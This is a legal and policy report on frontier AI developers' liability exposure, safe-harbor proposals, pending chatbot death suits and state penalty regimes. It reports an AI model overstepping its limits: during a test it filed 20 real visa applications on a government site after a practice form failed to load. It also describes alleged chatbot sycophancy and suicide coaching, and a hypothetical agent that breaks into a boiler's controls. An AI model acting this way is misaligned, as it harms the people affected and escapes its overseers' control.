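# How much legal liability frontier AI developers face, and whether protection from it would buy government access

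## What is being traded when a lab is offered protection from lawsuits?

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, people injured by a model and authors whose books a lab copied for training can sue the lab, and states can seek fines under their own statutes. A lab's liability exposure is the total it might have to pay on all such claims, with each payment weighted by its likelihood, plus the cost of defending against them.

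Some proposals would cut that exposure by removing or weakening some of the claims against a lab in return for government access. The lab would let officials or government-licensed private auditors see what they otherwise could not, such as an unreleased model, raw test results or the logs of a system that only employees use. In one version, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), labs that opt in to private certification escape lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 members of President Trump's AI task force recommended a narrower trade, in which federal agencies would ease liability so that companies would disclose more.

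### Why government would bargain for a look

Regulators can learn about a publicly sold model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' comparisons with their own models. They have no such evidence about a model that only a lab's staff use, so they cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Internal systems may also be riskier, because labs often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have privileges that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or starting to train another model.

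The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that nothing governed developers' internal use of their own models. That is no longer quite true, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in such use. But Kwon and Casper found that neither statute requires developers to hand over the underlying test data, provides a way to check the summary against that data, or defines the "extensive" internal use that is supposed to trigger a review. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view SB 53 more favorably, as a scheme that trusts companies to disclose and empowers public bodies to check what they disclose, but they also think California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

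A power to demand documents would not be enough either, because officials have to know about a system before they can request anything about it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would have no reason to ask about a purely internal system.

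Federal access to unreleased models depends on the labs' consent. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a June executive order, directs agencies to set up a voluntary process for examining new models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A requirement that labs disclose how they use AI to build their next models was still only an advocacy group's proposal in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

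An incident at Anthropic shows how much this depends on a lab's own candour. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force responded on 9 October by warning developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the warning a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. Five weeks later, the task force recommended lighter liability as an inducement.

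That turn has some logic, because liability can keep a company quiet. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observes that a lab may avoid investigating a model's risks, or writing them down, for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff prove carelessness.

### The claims and the payments

An invented case can illustrate all the terms. A lab called Alder releases an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A bakery owner tells the agent to cut the heating bill. The agent breaks into the building's control system and switches off the boiler's safety limits. The boiler explodes and injures a neighbour. Alder's testers had seen the agent get around access controls, but a manager read their memo and released the agent anyway. Alder had also trained the model on 2,000 heating manuals that it copied without asking their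 publisher, and it reported the accident to the state a month late.

The neighbour's claims belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can demand damages. The most obvious claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this care to people their activities foreseeably endanger, so it makes no difference that the neighbour never agreed to Alder's terms of service. The memo would be central to the case. If the bakery owner had blown up the boiler on purpose with the agent's help, the dispute would be over whether Alder should have foreseen and guarded against such misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that courts in different states could answer differently. Claims over misuse are the ones Ball would remove.

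The neighbour could also try product liability, under which a maker or seller answers for a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or a missing warning. The neighbour would argue that an agent able to override a boiler's safety limits is badly designed. This works only if the court counts the agent as a product, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often declined to do so for software outside a physical device. Under strict liability, the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness at all. Product liability is partly strict, though how much varies by state. Otherwise courts keep strict liability mostly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they are slow to add new ones.

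The two remaining claims are unrelated to the injury. The publisher sues for copyright infringement of the manuals. The state's attorney general brings a case under a state statute, which in this example sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents.

Each claim leads to its own kind of payment. Suppose that everyone wins:

- Compensation, which makes good the neighbour's medical bills, lost income and suffering, comes to $4 million.
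- Punitive damages, which punish Alder for releasing the agent in the face of the memo, add $12 million. These also go to the neighbour.
- Statutory damages are sums fixed by statute, per work or per violation, which Alder owes without any proof of actual loss. At an assumed $1,000 for each manual, the publisher collects $2 million.
- A civil penalty, a fine that goes to the state and not to any victim, costs $500,000.
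- Defence costs, meaning lawyers, experts and staff time, come to $3 million, and Alder would owe most of that even if it won every case.

The total is $21.5 million, of which $16 million goes to the neighbour. Before the trial, Alder would discount the neighbour's $16 million by the chance of losing. If that chance were one in four, the claim would add $4 million to Alder's expected liability, plus the cost of fighting it. The great majority of such cases end in dismissal or settlement, and the possible award matters mainly because it determines how much a settlement costs. The process is expensive for what it delivers. Ball estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort litigation, with the rest going to lawyers and administration.

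### The forms of protection

A safe harbor is a rule that removes, caps or weakens claims against a company that meets stated conditions. The table shows how five forms of protection, from strongest to weakest, would affect the neighbour's claim, assuming the neighbour would otherwise win the full $16 million.

| Protection | What the court does | What Alder pays the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Dismisses the claim, however good the evidence | Nothing |
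| Cap on damages, here $1 million | Hears the claim but limits the award | $1 million |
| Bar on punitive damages | Awards compensation only | $4 million |
| Affirmative defense | Rejects the claim if Alder proves that it met a stated standard | Nothing if Alder proves it, otherwise $16 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | Assumes that Alder took reasonable care until the neighbour disproves it | Nothing, unless the neighbour disproves it; then $16 million |

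The ranking is rough. An affirmative defense can end a case, which a bar on punitive damages never does, but Alder has to prove the defense each time. A rebuttable presumption helps most when there is little evidence of carelessness. Here the neighbour has the memo, which might be enough to rebut the presumption.

None of the five, as applied here, affects the publisher's $2 million or the state's $500,000. A lab considering an offer of protection has to check which claims against it the offer covers, because relief from tort liability doesn't help a company whose main worry is copyright.

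When a legislature grants a company immunity from tort suits, the government gets the access, but the people the company harms bear the loss. By contrast, an agency that promises leniency to a company for reporting an incident gives up only its own penalties. Tort law is mostly state law, so a state can waive only claims under its own law, and nationwide protection would require a federal statute that preempts, or displaces, state law.

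Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, is a well-known precedent for unconditional immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a shield that broad would be ill-advised for frontier AI. They are more open to conditional shields but still wary, because a company that is protected from lawsuits once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it.

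### The forms of access

Written reports are the lightest form of government access. They include the quarterly summaries under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as incident reports, which are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. Reports place little burden on a lab, and officials see only what the company chose to write.

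In pre-release testing, officials examine the model itself. CAISI, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has voluntary agreements with major developers to do this. Its focus is cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the June 2026 order, a lab may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models may enter these evaluations, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Because this testing is tied to release, it can miss models that a lab never intends to release.

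An audit of records examines the test data, incident logs and memos about whether to ship, as well as the summaries. Ball's certifying bodies would audit each lab once a year. Independent audits are also a main element of the voluntary commitment that six companies made at the White House in September 2026, which Duball described in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Any periodic check can go out of date because a lab can retrain an internal system daily, so an auditor's findings from January may describe a system that no longer exists by March.

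Resident inspectors would not have that problem. Kwon and Casper compare them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors who work on site at nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time. An inspector with the same access at a lab would see internal models as they changed, but would also see the lab's most valuable secrets, which makes this the hardest form of access for a lab to grant.

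### What is in dispute

One question is whether the legal exposure is large for companies of this size. The other is whether protection would remove enough of it to change what a lab chooses to do. Because the bargain is voluntary, a lab will accept it only if the protection is worth more to the lab than what it gives up by granting the government access.

One view is that the claims a lab would be protected from are too small for it to grant the government access in exchange. Ball's proposal assumes they are large enough that protection from suits over misuse would persuade labs to seek certification. A third view is that the exposure is large but should be kept, because the prospect of paying damages is what makes labs careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,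 2026). He has also said that the government cannot absolve the companies of their responsibility, as reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

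## What can a lab be made to pay when its chatbot or agent harms someone?

To win damages, an injured person must prove either that the lab breached a duty of care it owed them or that it sold a defective product. They must also prove that the breach or defect caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The lab can raise defences, the most far-reaching being that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech. Lawyers dispute all of these points when the case involves a language model. One of the fullest judicial discussions of them is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a company much smaller than the leading labs.

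Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who used the app, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, whose technology she said they had used to build the app. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

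### Duty and defect

Character Technologies argued that it had no duty to prevent a user's suicide because it had no special relationship with Sewell, like the one a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway found that the custody cases did not help Garcia. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk, and she held that releasing the app to the public fit that description. A frontier developer would find it hard to contest such a duty, because labs publish long assessments of their models' risks and can change or withdraw a model that they host.

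Proving a breach of the duty is harder. The plaintiff has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. Product liability may spare the plaintiff that proof, but only if the court treats the software as a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. They have been more willing when the fault was in how software worked. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit over a crash, because the plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

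Conway drew the same line in Garcia's complaint, allowing product claims over the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas or expressions in the conversations. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. Conway counted the app as a product only for claims about its design, so each account is partly right.

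That line is hard to draw for a general-purpose chatbot. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for people suing OpenAI list features of ChatGPT that they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details from earlier chats, and sycophancy, a tendency to mirror users and affirm their emotions. The memory is a feature in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI could switch it off. Sycophancy shows up only in the words the model produces, so courts could disagree about whether it is a design defect or expression.

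OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family of a Florida man named Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, coached him to suicide, in what Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described as apparently the first wrongful-death suit over that chatbot. Google made an argument similar to OpenAI's about Gemini in May 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide on the ground that a chatbot's changing outputs do not suit product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

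*The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog essay about social media under California law, offers a good reply to the service argument. It argues that a service normally involves someone doing something for a particular customer, whereas a platform company supplies the same mass-produced thing to billions of people. This reasoning applies to ChatGPT at least as well as it does to TikTok.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs have to show that its design was defective, usually by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. This is difficult, according to National Law Review, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs might get around this problem by comparing versions of the model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, blame ChatGPT's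 upgrade to the GPT-4o model. They could offer the earlier model as the safer design. In California, once plaintiffs show that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that courts should rely mainly on negligence instead. He argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover a foundation model whether it is a speaker, a tool or an agent. He also thinks negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. He sees gaps in product liability, including models that a lab releases for anyone to download and models that it uses only internally. The gap for internal models matters for any bargain over access, because officials can least observe those models. If a lab has little product liability to fear from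 them, a shield against product claims gives it little reason to let officials examine them.

A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the lab was careless. Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts ease this burden by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product law. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This is not current law, but it would make a large difference to a lab whose agent broke into a computer system.

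### Speech and Section 230

The First Amendment could end most of these suits. If it protects chatbot output, even negligence claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement to violence, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A chatbot's reply to a lonely teenager would rarely meet that test, which requires speech that is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

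In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared at this stage to hold that they were. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI system decide what counts as hateful has made any expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that AI system's decision than a human editor's.

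In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE objects that Conway presumed the answer, and warns that early rulings about a new medium can become defaults for decades. The digital-rights group EFF adds that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who build and use the chatbot, and that without any protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. These are serious objections to a broad rule that output is never speech, but much weaker objections to a claim that a company should have checked a child's age. The speech defence most threatens suits that depend on what the chatbot wrote, which include much of the litigation against OpenAI.

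Section 230 is a weaker defence, because it covers only content that other people provide, and ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. The statute counts a company as a provider of any content it is even partly responsible for creating, though a lab could argue that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. National Law Review considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed. OpenAI has raised it anyway, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case as Safety Research Lead*.

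Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 because their users make the videos and posts, but even they have had trouble invoking it. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to apply it to the state's allegations about TikTok's addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). One trial judge's tentative ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that plaintiffs who attack a product's design can avoid the statute even when other people made the content.

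### Whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which nobody else was responsible. They made exceptions, including for defendants who had custody of the person and for defendants who had caused the mental state that led to the death. Families suing OpenAI over a suicide mostly need an exception like the second.

The best-known of their cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help draft a note (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used the chatbot (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says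 ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI further argues that Adam misused the product (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI can present the hundred prompts as a safeguard that worked as intended, but the parents can answer that a system able to recognize the danger a hundred times should have stopped the conversation. Outsiders cannot judge which account better fits the full transcripts because OpenAI filed them under seal, according to Particle.news.

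To prove causation, a family that blames a missing warning must show that someone would have acted on it. Garcia said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this enough to let the claim proceed, but a jury would have to believe her at trial. Whether anyone would have acted on a warning depends on the family, just as the role of earlier illness depends on the user. A court therefore has to decide separately for each death whether ChatGPT caused it, although it can decide once whether ChatGPT is a product.

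### When the user harms somebody else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued, claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Her estate's case is in state court and his is in federal court, where OpenAI and its co-defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case or wait for the state proceedings. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law," Courthouse News reported. His ruling was about which court should hear the dispute and did not decide whether a company that contributed to a killer's delusions must pay the victim's family.

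The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concerns misuse more directly. A victim's family brought eight claims against OpenAI in federal court, National Law Review reports. One is negligent entrustment, a claim usually made against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

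If Florida law governs, the plaintiff can use the same rule that helped Garcia, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it owes a duty to the people it endangers. Florida also lets injured bystanders bring strict product claims, so the victims could be covered even though they had never used ChatGPT. But OpenAI has a stronger defense here than it would in a suicide case, because it could foresee that some users would be violent without being able to identify this one before he acted.

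The suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the shooter killed eight people, test that answer further. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content and did not tell the police. It said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which is a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Victims' families argue that it should have called the police.

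The dispute is therefore mostly about duty. People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. A lab does not treat its users, and courts may be reluctant to make it responsible for reporting them. But it does read their messages with automated systems and decide which users are dangerous enough to ban. The sums at stake also depend on where the case is heard, because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering, while California law does not cap them for these claims.

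In some cases a potential victim has warned the company about a particular user. A woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her sued OpenAI in April 2026. Days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order awarded no damages, but a company that has received such a complaint will struggle to argue that later violence by that user was unforeseeable.

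Liability for misuse thus probably depends on what the lab knew about the individual user. This gives labs a reason not to look at users' chats, since a lab that never looks can more credibly claim ignorance. Courts can weaken this incentive by asking what a careful company would have noticed.

### Agents and harm without physical injury

When an agent switches off a boiler's safety limits or breaks into a computer, it does more than convey an idea, and a court would have little reason to treat the act as protected speech. Many victims of agents will instead have difficulty recovering because of the kind of loss they suffer. Negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but much less readily compensates strangers who lose only money or suffer only distress. In the invented case of the lab Alder, the neighbour injured by the boiler has a conventional claim. If the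 agent had instead disrupted a supplier's website and cost the neighbour's shop a week of sales, a court might well reject a negligence claim for the lost income.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The change would also matter in chatbot cases, because some plaintiffs are living users who allege psychological harm. They made up three of the seven sets of plaintiffs who first asked San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate their suits, and the other four were suing over a death.

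When one company builds an agent or app on another company's model, *Garcia* suggests that the model developer's liability may depend on how closely it was involved. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI resembled technology that Google had made public. She let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that it had contributed its technology to the design and supplied computing infrastructure suited to the start-up's needs. Garcia also alleged that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers, which Conway thought could show that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product. A frontier developer that helps a business customer integrate its model could face the same two arguments, while one that sells standard access to thousands of customers is in a safer position.

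### The suits pending in December 2026

On 3 February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', from several California counties. Coordination keeps the cases separate but puts them before one judge, which avoids contradictory rulings and spares OpenAI the expense of fighting the same motion in several courts. OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing over Suzanne Adams's death, opposed it, probably in part because coordination can slow down the cases that are furthest ahead. The court halted all 12 suits until a trial judge took over, apart from some continuing exchanges over evidence.

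In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who by then were also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, The San Francisco Focal reports. One of the newest comes from the Lebanese father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says ChatGPT romanticized death through Stoic philosophy. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) includes an interview with him.

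Habib's case was one of four that a group of lawyers filed in San Francisco on one day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The same lawyers had already filed a dozen others. The allegations have also spread beyond suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a North Carolina woman to kill her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

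The 33 coordinated suits do not include those in other courts, such as the Florida State University suit and the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. Futurism put the total number of private injury and death suits against OpenAI at more than 50 in September 2026, which is plausible given how many are outside the coordinated group. State attorneys general have also brought cases, seeking different remedies.

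There is no known verdict against a frontier developer in a chatbot death case, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still unresolved in the coordinated suits at the start of December. The next stage will probably centre on documents. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to demand internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A government auditor would want much the same records. Lawsuits can already force a lab to hand them over, but courts often keep such material confidential, and plaintiffs get it only after someone has been hurt.

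In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, which would be the best evidence of what these claims are worth because they would show what an informed company will pay to avoid a trial. The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it.

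### What the pending suits could cost

An estimate of what a lab could be made to pay has to use figures from other industries. Three payments are useful because each came from an organization blamed for harm that someone else played a large part in causing.

- In 2022 the US government agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle 40 cases over the Parkland school shooting. The FBI had failed to act on a tip about the gunman. The average was about $3.2 million a case.
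- Also in 2022, insurers for the gunmaker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to the families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, or about $8.1 million for each family.
- In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system killed a woman and badly injured her companion. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla has contested the verdict.

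The table applies these values to 50 pending suits. It also assumes that OpenAI would pay defence costs of $1 million a suit in the low case, $2 million in the middle case and $3 million in the high case, whether it won or lost. These figures are guesses, and coordinating the suits should keep the costs down.

| Case | Compensation per successful suit | Total if every suit succeeds | Total if half succeed |
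|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $3.2 million | $210 million | $130 million |
| Middle | $8.1 million | $505 million | $300 million |
| High | $43 million | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

In the middle case, 50 suits at $8.1 million each come to $405 million, and defence adds $100 million. If OpenAI defeated every suit, it would pay only for its defence, between $50 million and $150 million on these assumptions.

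The most reasonable single estimate seems to be about $300 million, from the middle row with half the suits succeeding, but the evidence for it is thin. All three comparisons are famous cases in which somebody paid, so they leave out the many claims that failed. Some plaintiffs suing OpenAI are alive and allege psychological harm, which would usually bring a smaller payment than a death. But payments could also be higher than the comparisons suggest, because OpenAI can afford far more than Remington, which was bankrupt when its insurers settled, and juries may be especially sympathetic to the parents of teenagers.

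An average is also a poor guide to what will happen, because the suits against OpenAI share their main legal questions and are therefore likely to succeed or fail largely together. If California's highest court decided that chatbot output is protected speech, that could defeat most of the claims there. A decision that ChatGPT is a defective product would strengthen most of them and raise the price of every settlement.

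Punitive damages would add to these totals. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. Relatives cannot collect punitive damages for their own loss in an ordinary wrongful-death claim, but the dead person's estate can seek them in a separate claim, and many of the families are bringing both claims. The Tesla jury's punitive award was nearly five times the company's share of the compensation. The middle estimate if all 50 suits succeed is $505 million. It would rise to about $885 million if juries applied the Tesla ratio in ten of those suits, and to about $1.2 billion if they instead awarded nine times compensation in those ten, roughly the most that the US Supreme Court usually considers constitutional.

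A jump in the number of claimants would matter more. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination call chatbot litigation a "newly emerging mass tort", meaning a large set of injury claims over the same product or event. They put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. If 5,000 people eventually sued, or about one for every 13,500 of those users, they would collect $16 billion at the Parkland average and about $40 billion at the Remington average.

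Large groups of claimants usually settle for much less per person, partly because they include many people with milder injuries. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, the owner of the hotel the gunman fired from settled with about 4,400 claimants for $800 million, or roughly $180,000 each. At that rate, 5,000 claims against OpenAI would cost about $900 million. Whether the total was closer to $900 million or $40 billion would depend mainly on how many claimants had lost a relative or suffered a lasting injury, and how many could convince a jury that the chatbot was the cause.

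## What do state laws, attorneys general and regulators add?

A state attorney general who sues a lab for lying about safety does not have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death, and can ask for a fine far larger than any victim's loss. Statutes written for AI since 2025 mostly cap fines at a few million dollars per violation. Older consumer-protection statutes, which forbid deceptive and unfair business practices, set a smaller penalty per violation, but a state can argue that deceiving a million users is a million violations. People call both "state-law risk", but a frontier developer risks very little under the AI statutes, while the consumer statutes have helped push Meta into a settlement of at least $12.2 billion.

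### Penalties in the new AI statutes

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations.

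| Statute | Who may sue | What triggers a payment | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general only | Failing to publish or file a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, or breaking the lab's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York's attorney general only | Much the same failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
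| SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | Breaking the rules on disclosure, suicidal users or minors | No overall cap: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

New York's legislature passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul cut them to $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so only severe violations would draw the maximum of $1 million. Alder, the hypothetical lab that reported its accident a month late, could owe at most $1 million for the delay. SB 53 also penalizes developers for poor disclosure and for breaking their own commitments, but it leaves the harm itself to other law. A lab that accurately described a dangerous model, followed its own framework and released the model anyway would owe nothing under SB 53, though it might owe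 a great deal in tort.

SB 53 could still prove expensive indirectly, because the safety framework it requires a lab to publish contains public promises. If the lab breaks them, California could seek $1 million under SB 53 and might also argue that the promises deceived consumers, under general statutes that have no overall cap on penalties.

Among the new statutes, only SB 243 has damages that grow with the number of users. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if users might think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. If an update switched off those reminders for a million teenagers, the minimum damages would be $1 billion on paper, but each teenager would have to show an actual injury from the missing reminder, which should keep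 most of them out of court. OpenAI could also argue that a general assistant like ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot, but ChatGPT's memory and human manner make that argument hard to win.

### Multiplying a penalty by the number of people

Per-violation penalties can add up to very large sums, as New Mexico's case against Meta shows. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a jury found about 43.9 million violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act in statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech on Facebook. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would be about $219.5 billion. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the jury reached its total number of violations by accepting, on certain counts, that a statement had deceived the state's whole population of about 2.1 million, including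 people who did not use Facebook. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the conduct justified the maximum and then cut the total penalty to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

The method of counting violations therefore matters more than the penalty in the statute. Suppose Alder made ten false statements about its chatbot's safety in a state with 3 million residents, 600,000 of whom use the chatbot. The maximum penalty is again $5,000 per violation. If each statement is one violation, Alder owes at most $50,000. If each statement is a separate violation for every user, it owes up to $30 billion, and if the court counts every resident, as in New Mexico, up to $150 billion.

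Courts rarely award the maximum penalty for every violation, mainly because the statutes usually let the judge choose a lower figure after considering how deliberate the conduct was, how much harm it did and what the company can pay. The US Constitution also forbids fines grossly disproportionate to the offence, and a judge can count violations more narrowly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive leaflet or similar communication, half the maximum per violation.

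The theoretical maximum penalty in the states' case against Meta over teenagers was $1.4 trillion, almost Meta's entire market value, so ability to pay became the obvious problem. The law professor James Grimmelmann said such an award would bankrupt Meta and effectively leave the states owning it (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*). The judge called the figure "unreasonable" but also said Meta's own estimate of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360, *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

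New Mexico won a separate child-safety case against Meta in March 2026. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* explains that the jury's $375 million reflected the full $5,000 per violation. That implies about 75,000 violations. A judge later added $567 million.

| Case against Meta | Maximum on paper | Penalty or settlement | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
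| New Mexico, child safety, jury's penalty | $375 million | $375 million | 100% |
| New Mexico, privacy and content | $219.5 billion | $25 billion | 11% |
| Multistate, teenagers | $1.4 trillion | $12.2 billion guaranteed | 0.9% |

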